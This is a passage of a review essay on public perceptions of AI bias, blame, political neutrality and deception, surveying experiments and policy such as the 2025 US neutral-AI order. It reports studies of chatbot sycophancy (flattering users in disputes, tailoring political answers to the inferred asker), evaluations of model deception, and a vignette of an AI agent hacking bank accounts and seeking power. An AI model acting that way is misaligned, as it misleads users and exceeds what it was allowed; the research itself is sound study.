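The disagreement may arise partly because Mok and colleagues asked about fairness, while Bigman and colleagues mostly asked about outrage. A person can consider a machine worse than a human at a job and still be less angry with it. Bigman and colleagues' data fit this reading. After participants learned of the discrimination, they rated the fairness of AeonTech's hiring at 18 out of 100 when the company used the algorithm and 20 when it used the specialist, which was not a significant difference.

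The studies also differed in how participants learned about the bias. Bigman and colleagues' participants learned from an audit that women got lower ratings, whereas Mok and colleagues' participants saw a woman repay her loan after the model had predicted she wouldn't. Mok and colleagues' participants may have expected a statistical model in particular to get this right. The label could matter too, since "statistical model" sounds less impressive than "self-learning AI system".

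### Whether people blame AI less or more

Some later research treats people's tolerance of AI as established. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior*, for example, states that many psychological studies have found people more tolerant of AI than of humans when both make equally immoral decisions. But studies of blame, many of which concern accidents and bad advice, have had mixed results.

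*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two well-known results on blame and automated cars conflict. Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated driver shared control and both made a mistake, people blamed the machine less. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham asked about driving, medicine and military decisions. In two of their three studies, people put more blame on whoever had broken a norm, and the increase was about the same for humans and machines. A thesis, *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, found that people blamed artificial advisors more than human ones.

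There is also evidence that people are lenient towards AI. *Perceptions of violations by artificial and human actors* adapted 18 stories of human wrongdoing so that an artificial agent did the same thing. People were more likely to say that the artificial agent had done nothing wrong, and less likely to classify its behaviour as oppression. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which people were less willing to blame an AI for a bad outcome than for a neutral one. Stuart and Kneer argue that a bad outcome makes people look for someone who can really answer for it, such as the AI's creator.

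This conflict probably arises partly because the experiments studied different kinds of wrong. Prejudice is a large part of what makes discrimination offensive, so people may judge a machine less harshly if it seems to have none. When a human driver accidentally hits a pedestrian, people don't assume the driver acted out of hatred. A machine's lack of motive therefore doesn't excuse it for the same accident, and people may judge it mainly on its competence. No single experiment appears to have compared the two kinds of wrong directly, so this explanation is a guess.

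The results also depend on whom participants are allowed to blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm, such as a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the company that provided the AI, the person who used it and the victim.

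In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim instead of all going to the company. In many American states, a victim who bears enough of the fault could receive less compensation or none. The law can limit this problem by naming in advance the parties who share the fault. For certain discrimination claims about automated decisions, a 2026 Colorado law has courts divide the fault between the system's developers and the companies that deploy it.

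The way researchers ask about blame can produce a similar shift. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, Joo found in experiments that people blamed an AI more when it seemed to have a humanlike mind. They also blamed the company less when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame between the two, but not when they rated each separately. So people can blame an AI more without blaming anyone else less, though asking them to split the blame will make it look otherwise.

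### Bias that people know about and bias that they miss

In most of these experiments, researchers told participants about the bias or made it hard to overlook. When people know that an algorithm favours one group, they tend to condemn it. Lima and colleagues showed this in two experiments with 1,193 Americans, one on hiring and one on bail. Some participants read about an algorithm that treated all groups alike, others about one that favoured historically privileged groups, and others about one that favoured historically marginalised groups. The rest got no information about whom the algorithm favoured.

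People rated the algorithm that favoured the privileged as unfair, untrustworthy and lacking in objectivity, and they opposed its use. It got the lowest ratings in hiring, and in bail decisions it did about as badly as the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups. Liberals disliked it most, but conservatives also preferred an algorithm that treated everyone alike. Liberals and conservatives disagreed mainly about the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the even-handed one, while conservatives rated it as badly as the one that favoured the privileged.

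People therefore stop believing that an algorithm is objective when they learn whom it favours. Lima and colleagues didn't compare these reactions with reactions to a human decision-maker, so their results don't contradict the outrage deficit, in which people condemn a biased algorithm less than they condemn a biased person.

Outside an experiment, someone usually has to notice an algorithm's bias before people can react to it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, asked 260 German speakers to help choose candidates for two jobs. A simulated algorithm scored each applicant, and every applicant with a Turkish background had an equally qualified German counterpart. For half the participants, the algorithm scored the Turkish applicants about 10% lower and never put them on the shortlist. For the other half, it gave equally qualified applicants almost the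 same scores.

Afterwards, the researchers asked directly whether the algorithm had favoured Germans. Only 54 of the 130 people who had used the biased version said yes, as did 15 of the 130 who had used the unbiased version. If a similar share of the first group would have said yes whatever they had seen, only about a third of that group detected the bias.

More participants reacted to the algorithm's errors than could identify them. Participants changed the biased algorithm's scores more than the unbiased one's, and they were dissatisfied with its shortlist 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the unbiased one. But those who changed the scores more were no more likely to report a bias. They may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without noticing a pattern in the errors. A recruiter who does this could help one Turkish applicant but leave the algorithm unchanged.

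People who reported the bias rated the algorithm's objectivity at 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9 among those who missed it. Those who reported it also had less faith in the objectivity of algorithms in general. Noticing the bias may have made them sceptical, or sceptics may have been better at noticing it. People with more negative feelings toward Turkish people were more likely to miss the bias, though these feelings explained only about 5% of the variation.

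Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that the supposed objectivity of algorithms may keep people from seeing bias or from calling it bias. Their experiment can't confirm this, because no participants received the same biased scores from a human colleague. Most participants also had no experience in human resources, and each saw only two Turkish applicants per job, so professional recruiters who handle hundreds of applications might be better at spotting the bias.

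## How users judge the neutrality of real chatbots

In most experiments on biased algorithms, researchers invented the system and decided whom it would favour. Other studies ask people to judge answers from real chatbots. In a Verasight survey, about a third of Americans said generative AI is neutral, but both Republicans and Democrats tend to see a left-wing slant in what chatbots write about politics. People seem less likely to notice bias when a chatbot sides with them in a personal dispute.

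### Readers' ratings of political answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 language models from eight companies 30 political questions on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 judgments of the answers.

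Readers compared pairs of answers from different models without knowing which models had written them. Hiding the names matters because someone who knows Grok comes from Elon Musk's company, xAI, may expect it to sound conservative. Comparing two answers is also easier than scoring one. Two readers may disagree about what counts as "slightly left-leaning" but agree that one answer leans further left than another. With enough comparisons, researchers can rank all the models even though no reader sees every answer.

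Comparisons alone can't show whether any model is neutral, because the ranking would stay the same if every model moved the same distance to the left. Researchers therefore also need readers to say whether an answer is slanted and in which direction, which is how Hall describes the team's scoring. Under this method, an answer is neutral if American readers judge it to be neutral.

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that readers saw nearly all the models as leaning left in their answers to 18 of the 30 questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which readers saw as the most neutral. Models from xAI, which advertises unbiased output, had the second-strongest.

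In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of ratings covering the major models released by late summer 2025. This time readers rated Grok as the most left-leaning, and Google's Gemini was the only major model they didn't see as noticeably left-leaning. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five main models, so the result is hard to attribute only to Republican suspicion of technology companies.

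The slant was fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, readers saw less slant, especially if they were Republicans, and rated the answers as better. On the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that Americans disagree. Neutral answers also used words like "complex", "careful" and "balance" more often, so readers may have been responding partly to a cautious tone.

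### Why perceived slant doesn't measure truth

Readers' ratings of a chatbot's neutrality help predict whether people will trust it, but they can't show whether its answers are correct. Most academic economists would agree that tax cuts don't pay for themselves and that rent control does more harm than its supporters expect, yet a chatbot may sound left-wing for saying the first and right-wing for saying the second.

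An answer can also sound neutral but be absurd. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that both were bad and that people must decide for themselves. Google quickly fixed the problem. Hall cites this case and accepts that factual accuracy must sometimes take priority over avoiding perceived slant.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly avoided this difficulty by asking questions whose answers depend on values. But those questions have no correct answer, so "left-leaning" can only mean left of what American readers consider the middle. In Germany, whose constitution abolished the death penalty, an answer favouring abolition would hardly seem slanted.

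What counts as politically neutral can also change over time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a 2026 test in which the *Washington Post* asked six leading models political questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. An essay called *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* objects that the newspaper counted scepticism about tariffs as left-wing, although most Republicans shared that scepticism before Donald Trump changed the party's position. If so, the same chatbot answer about tariffs could have become "left-wing" because the party's position changed.

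Companies' own measurements look much more favourable. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* calls the company's models "near-objective" on neutral or slightly slanted prompts, and estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Hall objects that AI companies use their own models to judge slant, and that models' ratings often differ from people's.

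But the figures conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI's estimate covers everything people ask ChatGPT, presumably including many questions about recipes and code. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall studied only contentious political questions. A model could lean left on most of those and still show political bias in only a tiny share of all its answers.

### When the model adapts to the person asking

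Many researchers measure political bias by giving a model a political questionnaire and scoring its answers, without using human readers. These audits rely on the assumption that the model would give nearly the same answers to anyone. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this assumption in April 2026 with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026).

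They selected 500 questions from Pew surveys on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed most, and checked which party's respondents each model's answers resembled more. Sometimes they put a sentence before the question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view". The question and the answer options stayed the same. The table gives the range across the six models:

| Who was asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
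|---|---|
| Nobody specified | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Every model was closer to Democrats by default and closer to Republicans when a conservative was asking. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models assumed a particular kind of person was asking even when none was specified. When they asked the models to describe that person, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. 75% of the time, the models also predicted that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer. On this view, an audit partly measures how a model adjusts its answers to suit the person it assumes is asking.

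Törnberg and Schimmel show convincingly that models adapt to the person asking, but their explanation for the default slant, that models lean left mainly because they tailor their answers to academics, is less secure. A model might predict that the person wants to hear an answer because it treats that answer as correct. They also introduced the person as an ordinary American answering a survey, which should have removed much of the slant if their explanation were right. On the 30 most partisan questions, this moved the answers less than a tenth as far as introducing the person as a conservative did.

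The models may also have read "As a conservative Republican" as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right, whereas a model with firm political commitments should have resisted. But this pattern would also have appeared if all six models were imitating a conservative, because they would have ended up in roughly the same place and those that started furthest left would have moved the most. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of the effect probably comes from models following an implied instruction.

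An audit that doesn't specify a user is weak evidence of how a chatbot will answer a self-described conservative. The readers' ratings have the same limitation, because Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested the models' default answers and left personalisation for later work. If a chatbot has information about its user's politics, its answers may seem more neutral to that user than the default answers did to the readers in the study.

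### Warnings that a chatbot is biased

A chatbot may be persuasive partly because people think it is neutral. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change each person's mind over three rounds of conversation.

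Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who saw the strongest one. About 34% of the first group and 22% of the second abandoned the misconception completely.

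Another group read only that AI models can have biases, with no direction specified, and that developers try to correct them. The warnings about the other party reduced persuasion significantly more than this general message did. People therefore seem to react more to the idea that a chatbot is against them than to the idea that it is imperfect. Those who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more.

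Even with the warning, ChatGPT kept almost three-quarters of its influence, so perceived neutrality can explain only part of its persuasiveness. The warning also made people less accurate, because ChatGPT was arguing for the view held by most academic economists. Believing that AI is neutral can make people too trusting, but losing that belief doesn't necessarily make them better at judging arguments.

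### Flattery that sounds objective

The published version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) examines a bias with no political direction, in which a chatbot favours whoever is using it. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the community had decided they had. Eleven leading models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

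The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

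People who had talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

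These figures compare support with criticism, so they don't show how much flattery changes people compared with no advice. Some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. The study had no neutral version, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. This is a reason to doubt that users can easily recognise neutrality.

Participants rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the flattering chatbot more. Some described it as "objective" or "fair", and one praised its "helpful guidance free from bias". But according to the 2025 version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the few people who mentioned objectivity were about as likely to attribute it to the critical chatbot as to the flattering one. Neither chatbot was objective, since the researchers had decided in advance whose side each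 would take.

Agreement can feel like neutrality because people usually believe their own account of a quarrel is fair. An adviser who agrees with them therefore seems to see the facts clearly, and one who disagrees may seem biased. The chatbot also hears only the user's side. In the live conversations, the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so users had fewer reminders that another side existed.

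Belief in AI objectivity could add to this effect. When a friend takes your side, you may suspect loyalty or politeness, but a chatbot seems to have no reason to flatter you, though training on human ratings can reward a model for agreeing. Belief in AI objectivity is a plausible part of the explanation, but the experiments give it only mixed support.

In the experiment that asked about objectivity, the flattering reply had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. But the researchers measured this opinion rather than assigning it, so people may have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them. The researchers also told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the adviser more when they were told it was human, but the label didn't significantly change how right they felt or how willing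 they were to make amends, so flattery can work without any special faith in machines.

This seems to conflict with Hall's finding that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted political answers higher. People may want balance in public debates but support in private quarrels. They may also call political answers unslanted because they like them, which would partly explain the higher ratings.

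### Influence that people don't notice

People may also misjudge how much a biased system has changed their own judgment. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this using simple tasks with correct answers. In one, 120 people watched a display of dots and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, one with random errors, and a biased one that overestimated the percentage by about 25 points on average.

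Participants gave their own estimate in each trial before seeing the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it. Their estimates still shifted to the right when they worked with the biased algorithm. On average, they overestimated the percentage by 0.6 points before working with any algorithm and by 2.7 points with the biased one. In a follow-up with only the biased algorithm, this shift grew with practice.

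Afterwards, participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot measured the two influences as equal, though the accurate algorithm had improved participants' estimates and the biased one had distorted them. Some participants may have understood "influence" to mean advice they had deliberately followed, which would make their answers more reasonable. But people who notice only the advice they deliberately follow can't correct for other influence. The drift in the main experiment was only about two points out of 100, so the effect people failed to notice was small.

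Another experiment tested whether it matters that people think the adviser is an AI. Participants looked briefly at 12 faces and judged whether they were more sad or more happy on average. They then saw another answer and could change their own. Glickman and Sharot varied both the real source of that answer and what they told participants about it, with 50 people in each group:

| Real source | What participants were told | How often they changed their answer after a disagreement |
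|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% |
| Human | AI | 32% |
| AI | Human | 17% |
| Human | Human | 11% |

In one experiment, an AI learned to judge sets of faces from people who called 53% of the sets sad, when the correct figure was 50%. The AI exaggerated their error, calling 65% sad. Participants who worked with it and knew it was an AI called 50% of the sets sad at first and 61% in the final round. Those who believed it was human reached only 55%. People also changed their answers two to three times as often when they thought they were disagreeing with an AI rather than a person, even if the other answer came from a person.

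This is clearer evidence than the flattery experiments that beliefs about AI can increase its influence. The difference is probably due to the task, since averaging 12 faces in half a second seems better suited to a computer than deciding who should apologise. Deferring to the AI was also understandable, because participants knew it had been trained for the task and had no obvious way to tell that it was biased.

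Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men. After seeing such pictures, people more often chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. Nobody had told them that the pictures were objective or were evidence of anything.

### The US order on neutral AI

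On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order that made neutrality a condition for selling language models to the US government. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) warns that ideological biases built into AI can distort its output. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, agencies may buy only models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers.

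That December, the White House Office of Management and Budget set out the details in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires agencies to include the principles in new contracts for language models. It instructs that models prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete (quoted in Government Executive, 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) passed the requirements on in May.

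The rules are milder than Trump's language at the signing, where he spoke of "woke Marxist lunacy" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). The guidance doesn't ban any particular model, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Vendors have to tell agencies how they built, trained and modified their models, with some exemptions, such as for national security systems. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves, and Hall makes the same complaint about the companies' own bias tests.

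The case for the order is reasonable. A government that serves people of all parties shouldn't give them information from a model that argues for one side, and the readers' ratings suggest that most models lean one way. The success of a simple neutrality instruction also shows that developers can reduce the slant. Reducing it may be worthwhile even if no one can remove it entirely. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* argues that the way developers train models makes complete removal impossible, and that demands for neutrality can disguise demands for conservative values.

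A harder problem is deciding which questions call for neutrality. A model can present both sides on the death penalty, but it shouldn't do so on whether vaccines cause autism. People disagree about how it should treat many other questions, and no one can settle that neutrally. The order, for example, calls for models that don't take sides but describes diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "destructive" ideologies. Hall adds that presenting every view as equally open can favour the status quo, because it gives people no reason to change anything.

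The ban on intentional bias also leaves out much of the problem. A model can pick up a left-wing slant from its training texts without anyone intending it. A rule against ideology inserted by developers makes sense if a model is neutral until someone tampers with it, which is close to the popular belief that machines have no slant of their own.

Sycophancy is even harder to catch with a test of political balance. A chatbot that gave conservative answers to conservatives and progressive answers to progressives could average out to the political center, and both groups might call it fair, though neither would be getting neutral answers. A government reviewer who tested the chatbot without stating a political leaning might never see those slanted answers.

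## Studies of whether people think a machine can lie

In the main experiment on whether people think a machine can lie, nearly everyone called a robot a liar when it said something it knew to be false. Someone who believes that machines have no motives should instead say that a machine can give false answers but can't lie. Lying is harder to reconcile with that belief than leaning left or flattering users, which a chatbot can do without a motive. TechRadar's *Is ChatGPT lying to you?* defends a version of the view that chatbots can't lie, under the heading "Hallucinations, not lies". It quotes Sam Altman saying that chatbots do nothing unless someone asks and "don't have a sense of agency or autonomy".

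### What counts as a lie

According to Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?*, philosophers mostly agree that a liar asserts something they disbelieve. They disagree about whether the statement must also be false and whether the liar must intend to deceive. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) describes a classic study of everyday usage in which Coleman and Kay varied all three conditions. The speaker's disbelief mattered most to participants, and falsity mattered least. When someone tried to deceive a listener but accidentally told the truth, 70% still called it a lie.

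These conditions for lying don't include feelings. Someone who concludes that a machine can't lie because it has no feelings must also assume that a thing without feelings can't have beliefs or intentions. Kneer doubts this. A robot can store information and mark it as true or false, which is enough for a modest kind of disbelief. It can also have goals, which may be enough for a modest kind of intention.

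Researchers who test language models for lying or deception need a definition they can apply. *Did you lie?* (2026), an evaluation of lie detectors, includes an AI judge that looks for statements the model believes are false, so honest errors don't count. *ASSERT* (2026), an auditing method, looks for misrepresentations that matter to the user. It ignores belief and intent because a transcript can't show intent. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts a falsehood as deception only if it contradicts information available to the model and helps the model carry out its instructions. If a chatbot invents a court case because it doesn't know a real one, *ASSERT* would probably count this as deception, but the other two definitions would not.

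### The robot receptionist

Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 333, after excluding those who failed checks, answered too fast or weren't native English speakers. Participants read about Ken, a hotel receptionist, who was either an experienced employee or "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence". Ken knows that the manager, Mary, does paperwork on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to be disturbed. When a guest asks to speak to her, Ken thinks she is in her office but says she isn't in the hotel.

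In one version, Mary is in her office and Ken's statement is false. In the other, she has gone out on an errand without Ken knowing, so his statement happens to be true. Each participant read one version and answered yes or no to questions about Ken:

| Question and version | Robot: yes | Human: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did Ken lie? (statement false) | 92% | 92% |
| Did Ken lie? (statement true by accident) | 64% | 75% |
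| Did Ken intend to deceive? (statement false) | 85% | 83% |
| Did Ken intend to deceive? (statement true by accident) | 78% | 97% |

Kneer shows the answers about intention only in a chart, but his statistical model gives the percentages. For the robot's false statement, the log-odds of answering "no" were −1.718, so the share answering "yes" was

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.718}}\approx 0.85.$$

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human, and blamed both less when the statement turned out to be true.

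Most participants said outright that the robot intended to deceive the guest, which is evidence against the idea that ordinary people think machines have no intentions. Altman's point that chatbots only respond to requests does little to defend that idea, because the robot also said nothing until a guest asked it a question.

However, the story makes it easy to see a mind in the robot. The robot has a human name, "knows" and "thinks" things, and can make its own decisions. A participant who believed that robots have no thoughts would have had to reject part of the story. This description may also have increased the blame, as a humanlike mind did in Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024). Meier and colleagues likewise conclude that people hold machines to human standards when they see them as autonomous.

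Participants also couldn't answer "only in a manner of speaking." Kneer cites related work in which people could credit an AI with "knowledge" in scare quotes, but most declined that option, apparently because they meant the word literally. People may be more careful about attributing intentions, though. In another study he cites, participants were unwilling to say that an AI had intentionally made a painting or wanted to make one, even when they considered the painting art.

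In the German survey from 2023, only 31% of respondents agreed that AI language models can intentionally lie, whereas 85% of people who read about Ken the robot said that it intended to deceive. To answer a general question, people have to say what they believe about machines, but to judge a story they have to make sense of what one machine did, and they may do that without drawing on their general beliefs. Kneer mentions similar earlier findings that people implicitly treated robots as having minds in standard psychological tests but were unwilling to say explicitly that robots have them.

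### Why people see less intention in a biased algorithm

Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged by a biased hiring algorithm than by a biased human, and that lower perceived intention helped explain the difference. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites other research in which people judged that humans acted more intentionally and deserved more blame than AI for the same harmful action. Kneer's participants made almost no such distinction between a robot and a human who said something false.

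This may be because the stories differ in how much they reveal about what Ken and the algorithm know or want. Ken thinks Mary is in her office but says she isn't, which is hard to explain unless he wants the guest to believe him. In the hiring story, the algorithm could give a female applicant a low star rating by copying a pattern from old records, without representing anything about women, so the story leaves open whether it "knew" what it was doing.

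Lying and discrimination also involve different kinds of motive. Prejudice suggests dislike or contempt, which are close to feelings, but Ken could lie simply because it's part of his job. Someone could therefore believe that a machine can plan to mislead a guest but can't despise women. This would fit the distinction between agency and experience, which *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) also draws in people's beliefs about language models. The explanation is a guess, because neither experiment compared lying with discrimination.

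### A kind lie, a hidden camera and a feigned ache

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested three kinds of robot deception distinguished by the philosopher John Danaher: misleading people about the outside world, hiding an ability the robot has, and pretending to have a feeling or ability it lacks. Danaher's definition, quoted in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, covers any use of signals to create a false or misleading impression, so it doesn't require the robot to want anything.

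The 498 participants each read one story, and between 161 and 169 people rated each robot. They said whether its behaviour was deceptive, rated how deceptive it was from 0 to 100, and rated their approval from −100 to +100:

| What the robot did | Called it deceptive | Deceptiveness | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon | 55% | 62 | +23 |
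| Secretly recorded video while cleaning a holiday rental | 73% | 78 | −75 |
| Complained about soreness to a co-worker, though it couldn't feel anything | 55% | 60 | −39 |

The last story directly tests whether people think a thing without feelings can deceive. Participants read that the robot was "unable to have feelings", and most still called its behaviour deceptive. Its complaint of aching after carrying a couch was misleading only because it had no feelings.

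Some people did resist the idea that a machine can deceive. When Rosero and colleagues asked participants how they would justify the robot's behaviour, 28% of those who read about the feigned ache mentioned its programming or said it couldn't deceive, compared with 8% for the lie about the husband. For the hidden recording, the paper reports 19%, but its count of 25 people out of 161 comes to 16%. The view that machines can't deceive therefore seems to be a minority one, and people may be more likely to express it when the robot pretends to have an inner life.

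About a fifth of participants were unsure about each story. The researchers had expected more people to be unsure about the story with the feigned ache than about the others, because ethicists disagree about whether a robot's displays of emotion are deceptive.

People also judged deception separately from wrongdoing. On average, they approved of the lie about the dead husband, and many justified it as a way to spare the woman pain. They rated the feigned ache as about equally deceptive but disapproved of it.

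Participants rated the hidden recording worst, but it is unclear how much they blamed the robot itself. When Rosero and colleagues asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive, 111 of the 161 participants named the property's owner or manager. In the other two stories, more than three-quarters named no one else. Alignment researchers worry that an AI system might conceal an ability for purposes of its own, but the recording robot is a poor example of this because people can so easily suspect the owner.

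The three stories also differed in their settings, their victims and how much harm the robot could do. With only one story for each kind of deception, the experiment can't show that people generally think hiding an ability is worse than lying. It also didn't include a human who did the same things, so it can't show whether people are more lenient with robots.

### What ChatGPT users call deceptive

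For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people in the UK and the US who had received answers from ChatGPT that they considered deceptive, and interviewed 12 of them in January and February 2024. Because the study included only people who had had such experiences, it can't show how common they are.

The researchers use "banal deception" for cases where a technology misleads people because of how they perceive and use it, without the machine intending to. Choosing from a list of misleading answers, about 54% of survey respondents said they had received oversimplified answers, 47% outdated information, 40% factual errors and 16% fabricated stories. Most of these would not count as lying under the stricter definitions, because ChatGPT gains nothing from giving outdated information, for example.

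When asked who was responsible, 50% of respondents chose ChatGPT's designers, 21% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose its users. Nine of the 12 interviewees said ChatGPT hadn't deceived anyone intentionally, because it lacks consciousness. One, a robotics engineer, said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." Only one interviewee held ChatGPT solely responsible, because he had dealt directly with it and no one else.

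The interviewees were probably right that ChatGPT hadn't lied to them. But if a lack of consciousness rules out deception, as they reasoned, then even a system that systematically misled people to reach a goal wouldn't be deceiving them. One of the nine, a solicitor, acknowledged that people could deliberately train an AI to spread misleading information, but he didn't think ChatGPT had been trained that way.

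Zhan and colleagues have a better argument for their view that language models can't lie. They think a liar has to know whether a statement is true, while a language model only produces "bullshit" in the philosophical sense, talk that is indifferent to the truth. *AI Deception* replies that indifference and deception can be told apart. An indifferent speaker may sometimes benefit from a falsehood by luck, but if a model's falsehoods keep producing the same advantage in different contexts, training has probably taught it to produce them. This test doesn't require the model to be conscious, but it does require many observations, so a user can't apply it to a single bad answer.

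Most people kept using ChatGPT after it gave them misleading answers. Of the survey respondents, 54% used it as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Four interviewees trusted it less after noticing its errors. Others trusted it about as much as before because they had never expected it to be always right, and a few came to trust it more as they found it useful.

Most interviewees checked an answer only when the subject was important, and they found checking difficult outside their own field. The solicitor checked almost everything, but said of unfamiliar topics, "I would take [ChatGPT's response] as the truth." Spot checks are a sensible way to detect an incompetent system, because random errors will eventually turn up in a subject the user knows. They would work less well against a system that was accurate wherever its user could check and misleading elsewhere.

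### An AI agent that robs a bank

Newer experiments involve AI agents. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tests whether people treat a machine's choices as its own, though not whether they think it can lie. In the first study, 50 people from the UK and the US read a story in which a user tells an AI to make money and the AI does so by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. They also thought the AI was better able than the user to foresee the harm.

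The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself:

| What the AI decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the user told it to hack the accounts | 47 | 87 |
| To hack the accounts, after the user told it to make money | 74 | 50 |
| To seek money as a route to power, and to hack the accounts | 73 | 49 |

Participants excused the AI to some extent when it followed orders, as they might excuse a tool, but not when it had chosen the harmful method itself. They did not blame it more when it sought power. Alignment researchers would see a large difference between an agent that commits crimes to pursue its user's goal and one that develops a goal of its own, but participants seem to have reacted mainly to whether the AI chose to commit a crime.

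In the first study, 26% of participants' explanations for their ratings referred to intent or foreseeability, and 20% to autonomy. This suggests that at least some people thought of the AI as an agent with aims. But when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human robbed the bank, participants saw the human as the greater cause, even though the human did only what the AI had done in the original story.

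The researchers told participants what the AI had decided, just as Kneer told participants what Ken thought. The experiment therefore shows how people judge a misaligned AI once they accept that it exists, but not whether they would believe a report that a real one had behaved this way.

### Can something lie without wanting anything?

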